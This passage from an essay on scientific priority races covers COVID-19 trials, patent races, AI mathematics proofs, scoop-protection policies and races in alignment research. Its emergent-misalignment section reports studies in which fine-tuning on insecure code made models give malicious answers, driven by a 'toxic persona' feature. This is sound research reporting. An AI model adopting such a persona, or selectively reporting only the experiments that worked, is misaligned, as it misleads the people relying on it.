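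Smith, DeVito and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics*, criticized Jung and colleagues for not adjusting for other differences between the papers, such as the stage of testing a treatment had reached. In their own study, they compared 818 COVID-19 drug trials with two sets of earlier ones, using the public registers in which researchers describe a clinical trial and its design. They fixed their analysis plan before looking at the data.

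| Planned feature | COVID-19 trials | Random sample of earlier trials | Earlier trials for similar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 87% | 75% | 88% |
| Random allocation of patients | 82% | 70% | 83% |
| Blinding | 45% | 46% | 61% |
| Registration before the start | 68% | 74% | 67% |

The COVID-19 trials look better designed than the average earlier trial but no better than trials for similar conditions, and they used less blinding. After adjusting for features such as size and sponsor, Smith and colleagues found that COVID-19 trials were more likely to have a control group than the random sample of earlier trials, but less likely than the trials for similar conditions. They called their findings inconclusive.

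These results conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly cover different kinds of study. Only three of the 539 pairs in the earlier comparison were randomized trials, and most of the rest were studies of existing patient records, which a team can do in a few weeks. A trial takes months to organize and usually needs approval from reviewers who require a control group. Registers also record what researchers planned, and a team in a hurry may not follow a good plan.

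None of these comparisons can separate the effects of rivalry from those of urgency, because nearly every question about COVID-19 was urgent and had many teams working on it. The difference matters when judging whether accepting lower quality was a mistake. Even without a rival, it is right to stop sooner when results lose value quickly, as in Hill and Stein's model. Doctors with full wards in April 2020 could reasonably prefer a rough description of the disease immediately to a good one in October.

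The case of hydroxychloroquine shows how rough work can waste resources even in an emergency. Jung and colleagues describe how limited early data, including one poorly designed study that appeared very quickly, created enthusiasm for this malaria drug. By the end of June 2020, researchers had registered 230 COVID-19 trials involving it or a related treatment, and larger studies later failed to find the promised benefit. The early study took few resources to produce, but showing that it was misleading required a great many patients who could have taken part in trials of other treatments.

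### Patent races

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone on the same day, and few people now remember Gray. Economists have long modeled competition between firms as patent races, but mostly in theory. In IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), Neil Thompson explains how he and Jeffrey Kuhn identified real races. The patent office keeps new applications secret at first, so two companies can file for the same invention without knowing about each other.

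Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found that patent races are common, particularly in information technology. Only 0.02 percent of patents ended in an interference decision, but that figure counts only the overlaps that two applicants disputed until a decision was made. To measure the effect of winning, Thompson and Kuhn used a *regression discontinuity*, comparing firms that narrowly won a race with firms that narrowly lost. If luck decides close races, later differences between these firms are due to winning.

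According to Thompson, quoted by MIT Sloan, winners of patent races went on to do 14 percent more follow-on research, while losers were almost three times as likely to abandon the invention. But the loser usually gets a patent too, and in their slides Thompson and Kuhn (2019) describe races in practice as "winner takes more", in contrast to the winner-takes-all races of theory.

The tripled rate of abandonment should not be assumed to hold in science, because a firm that loses may have to find another technical route around the winner's patent, whereas a scooped crystallographer can use the winner's structure for free, and many do. The patent studies also do not measure whether racing firms produced worse inventions. Thompson does report that firms in races spend more on research and development. This is consistent with the idea that competition makes people work harder, but firms that spend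 heavily on research are also more likely to run into a rival.

### Famous mathematical problems in 2026

A case from mathematics suggests that haste need not produce errors. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions, which carried a million-dollar prize. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. On 1 September, its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The agents had a proof about 88 hours later. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it.

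Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They hurriedly published their results with a complaint from Buckmaster that OpenAI had started only after hearing of their work. He also said that OpenAI had not answered when he asked whether its model had trained on the drafts they had put into its coding tool. OpenAI denied any ties to other research, as Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Buckmaster said OpenAI also offered to wait for him to publish, or to let him write the paper on its result, but without Alpöge as a co-author.

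This was an extreme priority race. Three weeks passed between the breakthrough and OpenAI's proof, which is little time to write up hard mathematics. A rumour was enough to bring in a rival that could finish in four days, so a mathematician who wants the credit has good reason to publish at once or tell nobody. The Ukrainian news report *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026) describes the fear that AI companies will spend tens of millions of dollars to overtake the people who opened up a problem, and that mathematicians will become secretive in response.

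But the hurry could not have led to a false theorem, because the proof was formally checked. The check took about a sixth of the total time, and people then had to confirm only that the formal statement matched the question. In First Proof, an earlier test without such a check, language models produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten research problems, but only two were correct, Scientific American reported.

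On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, objected to the race on different grounds. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems. They argue that a solution used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because nobody could find one without it. Mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the proof, until a student could learn it from a textbook. According to the medallists, companies that treat famous problems as a benchmark want only the solution and often announce it in a rush, "leaving no time for a proper writeup", for isolating the new ideas or for citing earlier work.

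Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, defended AI mathematics in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. It may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, and he thinks this could help them decide what is worth understanding. If famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, he considers that a discovery in itself.

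M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, argues in the same place that universities have counted papers and journals have competed for results for decades, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing what the profession rewards. His argument suggests that the companies took their idea of success from mathematicians, though it does not resolve the medallists' worry.

Mathematicians have also criticised OpenAI both for releasing results in bulk and for withholding them. On 6 October the company published more than 700 files at once, which the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". Three weeks later, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted a statement from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence that asked the company to stop holding back another piece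 of work. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean version, and the group replied that this was now complete and that everyone should have the same access. Waiting for the Lean check protected readers from errors, but it also kept outsiders from starting to study the work.

### What it costs to find and repair a flaw

The harm a rushed result does depends heavily on what others must do to correct it. A computer can reject a faulty formal proof before anyone relies on it. A crystallographer can correct a badly refined protein model from the original data, but must grow new crystals if the originals were poor. To expose a false link between a gene and a disease, another team needs a new group of patients, though some team usually wants to test a prominent claim. Reanalysis cannot fix a clinical study that was too small or too short, and doctors may act on its results while a better study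 is under way. Racing is therefore most dangerous where a proper check takes about as much work as the original research and earns little credit.

Easy checking does not improve the parts of a paper that the check leaves out, and may make them worse. Once a computer has certified a proof, the team's claim to priority is safe, and spending another month explaining the idea or tracing its origins brings little extra credit. Scientists under pressure save time on work that nobody measures, which in mathematics now means the exposition.

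Poor exposition can at least be repaired, since a correct proof stays correct while others work out what it means. Nguyen is counting on other mathematicians to do that work. The medallists are less sure that enough of them will be willing, and the priority rule gives some reason for doubt, because whoever explains the proof will be too late to get credit for solving the problem.

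## Attempts to weaken the reward for being first

Scientists, journals and conferences have tried to reduce the penalty for coming second, or to stop races before anyone has to hurry. They have rarely checked whether this improved the research.

### Leaving a colleague's crystals alone

In the early days of structural biology, a team that had grown crystals of a protein would announce that it had done so, often in a paper, and other crystallographers would usually let that team solve the structure. Hill and Stein describe this as a strong "hands off" norm that the community enforced informally.

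It suited crystallography because most of the uncertainty comes early. Nobody knows whether a protein will crystallize, so it helps to have several teams trying. Once one team has usable crystals, the rest is mostly work that takes patience, and a second team adds little except pressure to hurry. In Hill and Stein's model, a team working alone from this point takes exactly as long as is best for science.

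The earlier worked example of the model illustrates the possible gain. The table shows the project's expected value as a share of its potential, assuming that the winner of a race takes all the credit and the teams' chances of starting stay the same.

| Arrangement | Each team has a 90% chance of starting | Each team has a 50% chance of starting |
|---|---|---|
| Only one team tries | 0.64 | 0.36 |
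| Two teams race to publish | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Two teams try, and the first to start finishes alone | 0.71 | 0.54 |

Reserving a project for the first team to start it works best in both cases, because this keeps the benefit of a second attempt without the rush. A team could claim a protein with its first poor crystals, as zoologists claimed barnacles with two-line descriptions, and then keep everyone else waiting for years. But it could also take its time growing better crystals, and poor crystals may explain much of the lower quality of important structures. Another drawback is that nobody produces the second structure that might expose a mistake.

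The norm broke down as the field grew and the number of unsolved structures dwindled. A small group who all know each other can shame a colleague who breaks a norm, but this is much harder in a large field where many laboratories want the same few proteins. Once some laboratories ignore the norm, a laboratory that announces it has crystals only tells them which protein to hurry with. Crystallographers became secretive about their work. Hill and Stein do not estimate whether structures were better under the norm, and a simple comparison of old and new structures would mostly reflect improvements in technique.

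### Journals that accept the second paper

Scooped papers get fewer citations mostly because they appear in less prestigious journals. Editors could therefore remove much of the penalty for being scooped by being more willing to accept these papers.

The more limited form of scoop protection covers a paper only after it has been submitted to the journal. *Genes & Development* adopted a policy of not rejecting a paper under review because a competing paper had been published first. *An Editor's rave review*, a scientist's tribute to the editor responsible, describes how well-connected authors at other journals might get their own papers sped up when they heard about a competing one. *Creating a smoother path to scientific publication* describes a similar policy at *Molecular Oncology*. In December 2016, EMBO Press went further and began protecting papers from the day their authors posted a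 preprint, a public version released before peer review, according to ASAPbio's *The EMBO Journal announces “extended scooping protection” for preprints* (2016).

These policies protect authors from slow reviewers, but they do not encourage anyone to spend longer on the research. A team that fears a rival still has to hurry, because it now needs to be first to submit or post its paper instead of first to publish it.

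Other journals also protect papers that arrive after a rival's. The biologist Eve Marder (2017), in *Beyond scoops to best practices*, wrote that *eLife* would not penalize a paper if a similar one had appeared "a few weeks or months earlier", since both groups must have been working at the same time. She set no fixed limit, but warned authors not to expect the same leniency for repeating work published years earlier.

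In *The importance of being second* (2018), the editors of *PLOS Biology* gave scooped authors six months to submit their work after a rival's paper or preprint appeared. They might consider later submissions individually, and every paper still had to meet the journal's usual standards for depth and importance. PLOS extended the policy to all its journals in 2020 (*making strides in research reporting*, 2021). The current policy, PLOS's *Complementary Research*, requires authors to cite and discuss the paper that scooped them, and lets journals allow more than six months if the authors had already posted a preprint.

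*Nature Communications* chose a looser rule in *Strength in numbers* (2020). It ignores rival papers that appear during review or revision. For new submissions, a recent similar paper does not by itself justify rejection if the two studies were clearly independent. The editors decide what counts as recent.

A fixed window affects when a team stops working, which is the decision that matters most for quality. A team that could submit today but would like to repeat an experiment still has six months to submit to a PLOS journal if a rival publishes first, so it can repeat the experiment without losing its chance there. Structural biologists said they would cut six months from a project if they had a likely rival, so the window is about the right length for that field.

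However, scientists often hope to publish somewhere more prestigious than *PLOS Biology*. Hill and Stein note that in 2019 *Science* still asked its reviewers whether a paper's conclusions were novel or too similar to published work. Leading journals rarely accepted papers submitted after a rival had scooped them. In *PLOS ONE*, which has never required novelty, about 40 percent of the scooped papers had been submitted after the rival's structure came out. A team aiming for *Science* therefore has to hurry even if *PLOS Biology* would allow it more time. Hill and Stein's data end in 2017, so they show the problem that the six-month window was meant to solve but not whether it worked.

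The six-month window also does little for teams that are far from finishing. Teams that carried on after losing the race before they had deposited a structure released theirs 2.1 years after the rival on average. Some such teams might now hurry to submit in time instead of extending the paper to cover what the protein does. Their result would confirm the rival's sooner, but biologists would learn less that was new.

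### One paper that the window saved

*Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped* (Kim and Corn, 2018) describes an early use of the *PLOS Biology* policy from both sides. Jacob Corn's laboratory in California had found that some of the guide molecules used in CRISPR gene editing provoke an immune response in cells. By 21 February 2018 the paper was written, and *PLOS Biology* had responded positively to an enquiry about it. Two days later, Corn learned that Jin-Soo Kim's laboratory in South Korea had published much the same conclusion. He assumed his own paper would go unpublished until the editor told him about the new policy. His group submitted it on 26 February, and the journal published it in July.

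Kim was pleased, because a respected laboratory had confirmed his result and would draw attention to it. The two groups had used different cells and guide molecules, so together the papers showed that the effect was fairly general. But Corn's group did no further experiments after seeing Kim's paper. The policy was valuable because it rescued good work that was already complete, but it did not make that work more careful. It could do so only if scientists knew about the protection months earlier and trusted it enough to slow down.

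There is little published evidence beyond this case. PLOS's blog post *The importance of being second* says that the scooped papers its editors had considered for publication were thorough and of high quality, but doesn't give their number. Emma Ganley, who ran *PLOS Biology* when it introduced the policy, looked back on it in Parthasarathy, Bloom and Ganley's *PLOS Biology at 20* (2023) but gave no figures either. *Creating a smoother path to scientific publication* suggests that a second paper can often get as many citations as the first if it appears within weeks or months. Hill and Stein's results support this only for the shortest delays.

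No one appears to have tested whether scoop protection raises the quality of research. Structural biology would suit such a test because a researcher could compare the PDB scores of structures in journals with and without the policy, before and after it began. The comparison might miss an effect, since authors seldom know at the start of a project which journal will take the paper.

According to eLife's *Review Process*, the journal now reviews only papers that are already public as preprints, and it publishes every paper it reviews. Once review has begun, a rival's paper can no longer prevent authors from publishing in *eLife*, but editors still choose which papers to review.

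### Exclusive use of data

Astronomers have a formal arrangement that resembles the old crystallographers' norm. Observatories commonly give a team that wins telescope time sole use of its data for a limited period. On the James Webb Space Telescope this is usually a year, after which anyone can download the data, though some programmes release theirs immediately. During that period, the team can analyse the data without worrying that somebody else will publish from it.

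A twelve-month exclusive period gives a team sole use of its telescope data, but another team can still observe the same object with a different telescope and publish first. The end of the period also acts as a deadline. If a careful analysis takes eighteen months, anyone in the field can use the data to compete with the team for the last six.

The Protein Data Bank keeps structures secret before publication, but this comes too late to encourage more careful work, because crystallographers have already decided to stop improving a structure by the time they deposit it. Nobody seems to have measured whether longer exclusive periods, in astronomy or elsewhere, lead to better papers.

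### Preprints as proof of who was first

A preprint has a public date, so its authors can prove when they had a result without waiting for a journal to publish it. *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), a paper on preprints in computing, calls the fear that they lead to scooping "a common myth" and says there is little evidence for it. *On the value of preprints*, which takes the perspective of early-career researchers, acknowledges that a laboratory with more resources could repeat an experiment from a preprint and publish it in a journal first.

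A preprint's date would show who came first, but that helps only if other people care about it. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* points out that scientific priority depends on the customs of each community, rather than on written guidelines like those patent offices follow. If a hiring committee counts only journal articles, an earlier preprint may not help much.

Preprints also don't reduce the reward for being first, and they may intensify the race. When two teams submit to journals within weeks of each other, the speed of their reviewers may decide who publishes first, so finishing a week earlier gains little. If both post preprints, that week decides the race. *eLife*'s editors worried about this in the spring of 2020, when many scientists were posting preprints to establish priority. In *Publishing in the time of COVID-19* (Eisen, Akhmanova et al., 2020), they said that a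 rival's preprint would not count against a paper if the groups had worked simultaneously, so that authors would not feel pressure to post too early. It is not known whether this reassurance changed anyone's behaviour.

### Acceptance before the results

In a *registered report*, reviewers assess the plan of a study before the researchers collect any data. PLOS Biology's *other article types* explains that the journal provisionally accepts the paper if the question is important and the methods are sound. The researchers then have less reason to cut the sample short or drop a control, because reviewers have already approved the sample size and controls. Negative results are publishable too, which reduces the problem of unpublished failures that Ioannidis described. Preregistration was also among the reforms that worked in the simulation by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan.

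The format moves the competition to the planning stage, where rushing can produce only a poor proposal, which reviewers can still ask the team to improve. But it may expose the idea to rivals. *PLOS ONE* publishes the plan as a separate article before the study is complete, and reports receiving over 300 such submissions in the first year. A faster laboratory could read the plan and carry out the study, though the authors would at least have a dated record of their idea.

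Registered reports in psychology support their authors' hypotheses much less often than ordinary papers do, which suggests less selective reporting. This is weak evidence about racing, because authors choose the format and those who fear a rival can avoid it. The format also suits research that tests a stated hypothesis better than research where a promising lead may turn up at any time.

### Conferences with fixed deadlines

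Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at large annual conferences, whose reviewers compare each paper with earlier work. Because new preprints appear every day, the conferences tell reviewers not to reject a paper for resembling very recent work. NeurIPS, one of the largest, had a mid-May deadline for its 2025 meeting and treated papers that appeared online after 1 March as concurrent. ICLR, another leading conference, has used a window of about four months, and excuses authors for missing work that has appeared only as a preprint.

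Conference deadlines reduce the protection these windows give. Suppose a rival posts a preprint on 1 April and a team needs until the middle of June to finish its experiments. The team misses the NeurIPS deadline in May, and by ICLR's, usually in late September, the preprint is nearly six months old and no longer counts as recent. The team would have done better to submit an unfinished paper to NeurIPS. A window that ran until the next major deadline would remove this incentive to submit unfinished work, but nobody appears to have studied how the length of the window affects the quality of submissions.

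### Reasons to keep the reward

Hill and Stein found evidence that racing harms quality, but they do not recommend less competition overall. Competition probably makes scientists work harder, and society gains from the extra effort because everyone can use the results. It may also draw the most able people into science if they are the only ones who can expect to win. The evidence that competition increases effort is mixed, and is stronger for firms in patent races than for players in the tile game.

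Weaker rewards for being first would also delay some results, because scientists who are less worried about being scooped take longer. The reform is meant to give them that time, and for most protein structures the delay is probably worthwhile, though it would be harder to defend during an epidemic. To reduce the delay, *eLife* encouraged authors to post a preprint when they submit, but this doesn't shorten the months before submission.

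Copying is the most awkward problem. Dasgupta and David pointed out that a second team cannot prove its independence, so a journal that protects runners-up risks rewarding people who read the winner's paper and quickly repeated the work. Corn raised this worry himself, noting that research is always easier once you know the answer, but thought the short window and a conversation with the editor dealt with it. A dated preprint, a registered plan or a confidential deposit like the PDB's would be better evidence of independence, but many honest teams have none of these when a rival publishes.

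A scoop-protection window should be long enough for a team already working on a result to finish, but too short for someone to copy the result after reading the competing paper. Six months may achieve both in crystallography, because a copyist still has to grow crystals. In machine learning, a competent group with enough computing power can sometimes reproduce a result in a few weeks, while an honest team may need longer to finish its experiments. In that case, any window long enough for the honest team would also give a copyist enough time.

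## Crowded topics in AI alignment research

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to detect when they do not. Teams in this field have sometimes published nearly the same result within weeks of each other. But alignment has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank's quality scores, and Hill and Stein's survey did not include computer science. The effect of racing on alignment research must therefore be inferred from individual cases and from evidence about other sciences.

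### Two teams and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. Researchers want to read these numbers to see what a model is representing, but the individual units that produce them, called neurons, are hard to interpret. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, suggested that this happens because a model represents more features of text than it has neurons. The paper listed three ways to separate the features, including *dictionary learning*, which looks for a large set of patterns such that every list of activations is a combination of just a few of them.

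In autumn 2023, two teams showed that a simple form of dictionary learning, the *sparse autoencoder*, worked on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a set of feature strengths c, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The squared term penalises mistakes in rebuilding the list, and the term with α penalises using many features at once.

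Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) published first, releasing *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September. They belonged to small research organisations such as EleutherAI and Apollo Research, and Cunningham had help from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October. Both teams found features that were much easier to interpret than neurons, such as one that activates only on apostrophes and one that activates on Arabic script.

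The two teams knew about each other. Cunningham and colleagues thanked Adam Jermyn, a main author on Anthropic's paper, for comments on earlier drafts. Bricken and colleagues wrote that others had "independently investigated" the approach, and named Cunningham's paper as the culmination of that work. In *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, the blogger credwood wrote that Anthropic had spent a year "teasing" this line of research while showing results only for toy models. This was a priority race, but with much less secrecy than in Hill and Stein's model.

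Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic addressed a weakness that Cunningham and colleagues had reported in their own method. When Cunningham's group applied the method to one type of layer in the model, many features were "dead", meaning that they did not activate on any text. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret. Bricken's group checked for dead features during training and reset them to match data that the autoencoder was representing badly.

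Logan Smith, one of Cunningham's co-authors, had reported earlier that many features activated on every instance of a single word or letter, which seemed a waste of the model's capacity. Bricken and colleagues found that this happens when the dictionary is too small. A larger dictionary replaces one feature for the letter P with many, each for P in a different context. They also confirmed some of Smith's other findings, including a feature that detects German.

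Anthropic studied a model with a single layer, whereas Cunningham and colleagues studied models with several. Cunningham's paper also showed, as Anthropic's did not, that its features could locate more precisely how a model works out who receives the snack in a sentence like "Alice gave a snack to". Anyone deciding in late 2023 whether to trust the method was better off having both papers than only one.

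Researchers now treat the two papers as a pair. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) lists them one after the other in its references, and a 2025 paper from OpenAI cites them together in one set of brackets. Bikard's program looks for this citation pattern to identify simultaneous discoveries. The method is still in use, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes it as a scalable way to break activations into interpretable features.

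### Explaining emergent misalignment

Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a surprising result about *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*, and within months several papers had tried to explain it.

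Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in much smaller models, including one with 14 billion parameters that gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while remaining almost perfectly coherent. Soligo and colleagues found that different fine-tuning had changed models internally in nearly the same way, so the researchers could use the change in one model to suppress misbehaviour in another. OpenAI's team published its own explanation in June 2025, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The paper called the others "concurrent works" that corroborated its findings.

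Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and looked for the features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They tested the top 1,000 by adding each to the normal model's activations, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misbehaviour. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made normal GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. They concluded that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens its tendency to imitate villains.

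Wang and colleagues also tested Betley's result with a stricter definition of misalignment. An answer counted only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, so merely wanting more power did not count. The effect remained, and it also appeared after training on bad advice in eight other subjects, from health to car maintenance. To test whether the fine-tuned model had simply copied a bad character from the model that wrote the training answers, they trained other models by reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer and no text to copy. Those models became misaligned too.

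Papers from 2026 have mostly confirmed this explanation and filled in gaps:

| Paper | What it confirmed | What it added or qualified |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, July | Persona-like directions control the behaviour | Found the directions before any misaligned fine-tuning, and compared them with random ones |
| Vetter and colleagues, August | Persona features appear in four models whose weights anyone can download | Human-written text about villains does not reliably cause the effect |
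| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, October | Earlier work had found similar internal directions across models | Asked whether the same components produce the behaviour in each |

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) includes a random-direction control that a hurried team might skip. If removing a persona direction improves a model's behavior, researchers should check that removing a random direction of the same size does not. The paper also argues that extracting the directions from a model before it becomes misaligned helps to distinguish a cause from a mere description of what changed.

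Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the persona features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Wang and colleagues had found a hint of this in 2025, when ordinary human-written data produced broad misalignment only under special conditions.

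They had also written that they had a limited understanding of how the features lead to behaviour, and that going further might require studying the model's circuits. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) took up that question sixteen months later. These later papers do not suggest that the race produced a false result. It may have produced a less complete one, but nobody knows whether Wang and colleagues would have run more controls if they had had no competitors.

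### Whether researchers agree on what matters

Hill and Stein set out three conditions under which their findings should apply to another field. Researchers must agree on which projects are important and be able to identify them in advance, coming second must be a significant disadvantage, and more time must improve the work.

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the structural biologists' map of unsolved proteins. Nobody could have raced Betley and colleagues to explain a phenomenon that nobody had noticed, but their paper made the next question obvious to everyone who read it, and the second race began. The sparse autoencoder race began similarly, after *Toy Models of Superposition* described a problem and named possible solutions. Both races followed a pioneering result, as in the model by Bobtcheff and colleagues. In alignment, the pressure to hurry should therefore be strongest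 on the obvious sequels to a famous result and weakest on work that opens a new topic.

Unpublished work inside companies makes it harder to know how crowded a topic is. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues revealed that they had spent "a significant amount of time" trying to build models in which each neuron represented only one feature. They had given up because a model often predicts better when a neuron responds to several features, even if it has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. An outsider who tried the same approach during that time could not have known that it would not work.

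Hidden work can also cause needless haste. Alignment researchers who know that a large company is interested in their topic may overestimate the risk that it will scoop them, just as structural biologists overestimate their own risk of being scooped. Credwood's post shows that people outside Anthropic knew of its interest well before it had more than toy results to show. Some of them may have rushed their work, and others may have chosen another topic, which would have left no trace.

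### What it costs to come second

Neither sparse autoencoder paper seems to have suffered much from the other. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted Cunningham's paper for its 2024 meeting (listed in the programme as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic's paper came out second and still became a standard reference. This fits Hill and Stein's finding that a delay of about a month made no measurable difference to a protein paper's citations. Machine-learning conferences also help by excusing overlap with very recent work.

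Forum posts may further reduce the harm from competition. Cunningham's project grew out of an interim report that Lee Sharkey and two colleagues had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged such interim reports in their introduction. If researchers can get credit for a result they openly describe as partial, they have less reason to present it as finished. A structural biologist with half a protein structure has no similar option, because posting it would mainly alert competitors.

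But in these cases both teams finished within weeks of each other and published. A team that abandoned its work on seeing Anthropic's paper would have lost much more, and no one would have cited it. As in the protein races, a little-known team that loses to a famous one probably gets the smallest share of the credit. A small group that expects to compete with Anthropic or OpenAI therefore has more reason to hurry than the company does, especially if its members need a paper to get their next grant or job.

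Company researchers may be under less pressure, because their salaries depend less directly on publications. In this respect they loosely resemble the structural genomics groups, but companies also want publicity and compete to hire the same people. OpenAI's response to rumours about the Millennium Prize problems suggests that a company can care a great deal about being first.

### Whether more time improves the work

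Hill and Stein point out that extra time may not help in fields where quality depends on chance breakthroughs instead of steady effort. Alignment research needs both. Coming up with an idea such as the toxic persona is partly luck, but testing it against random directions or replicating it in another model takes steady effort, and a team that stops early has less time for these checks.

Some of the difference between the two papers came from computing resources and would have existed without a race. Cunningham and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million lists of activations, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, used 8 billion, at least 160 times as many, and found that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret. Another month might have helped Cunningham's team reduce the number of dead features, but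 it would not have given them Anthropic's computing power.

Flawed studies can be corrected quickly when anyone can repeat the experiment. Cunningham and colleagues released their code, so another group could change one setting and have a new result the same day. By contrast, Hill and Stein note that when AstraZeneca accidentally gave some volunteers half doses in its COVID-19 vaccine trial, correcting the study would have required new volunteers. An alignment paper that reports an unfinished method with working code does little harm, because another team can continue from where it stopped.

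Errors in research on a company's private models are harder to correct. Outsiders could not rerun Wang's analysis of GPT-4o because OpenAI does not publish that model's weights. They had to use other models, as Vetter and colleagues did fourteen months later. Their agreement with Wang is more valuable because a mistake peculiar to GPT-4o would probably not have appeared in four unrelated models. But if Wang's team had made such a mistake, it might have gone unnoticed for over a year.

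Researchers also have no agreed way to judge the quality of this work. Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" looking for a single number to show whether an autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory. Cunningham and colleagues saw a smooth trade-off between using few features and reconstructing the activations accurately, which they took as some evidence that no single decomposition is correct. Two feature dictionaries can differ without either being wrong. A second paper on the same alignment topic is therefore less redundant than a second structure of the same protein, and it is also harder to tell whether the first paper was rushed.

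Some flaws are nevertheless easy to measure. Cunningham and colleagues reported that when they replaced the activations in one layer of a small model with their method's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. A team worried mainly about being scooped could have left this test out, making it hard for readers to tell how much information the method was losing.

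### How AI agents change the race

AI agents, models that carry out tasks largely by themselves, now do some of the work in these projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where they still perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the main figures. Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), at the evaluation group METR, say that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

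Rushed teams skip many tasks, such as running controls, that careful teams leave until last. If an AI agent can rerun an experiment with a control overnight, a team has much less reason to leave the control out. But rival teams have agents too, and may finish sooner or enter the race later.

Hill and Stein's model gives a rough idea of how these effects combine. Suppose agents double the speed of the work, so that a project takes six months to reach the quality that used to take a year. The table uses the same quality growth and 10 percent discount rate as the earlier worked example, and assumes the teams expect a 71–29 split of the credit.

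| Situation | Time spent (years) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No agents, 50% chance of a rival, starts within a year of each other | 1.54 | 0.79 |
| Agents double the speed of work | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| The chance of a rival also rises to 90% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Rivals also start within six months of each other | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Faster work alone raises quality, because researchers get more done in each extra week while the risk of being scooped that week stays the same. The gain shrinks if AI agents also make it easier for rivals to start. Quality falls if rivals start closer together, because each week of delay then carries a greater risk. This case, shown in the last row, is plausible for the obvious follow-up to a famous result, because everyone learns of the result on the same day. On a neglected topic, agents should make the work faster and better.

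Access to coding agents is also unequal. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of them a day, far more than a trainee on a grant could afford. In the model by Bobtcheff and colleagues, a slower researcher rushes more when a faster one speeds up. If this happens in alignment, smaller teams would use their agents to publish before a company does, while the best-funded teams would have time to run extra checks with theirs.

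The model assumes that researchers use all the time they save well, but they may prefer to finish earlier, like the players in Tiokhin and Derex's tile game. Agents also make it easy to try twenty versions of an experiment and report only the one that worked, which would fill a crowded topic with the chance findings that Ioannidis described.

### When a fast result is worth more than a careful one

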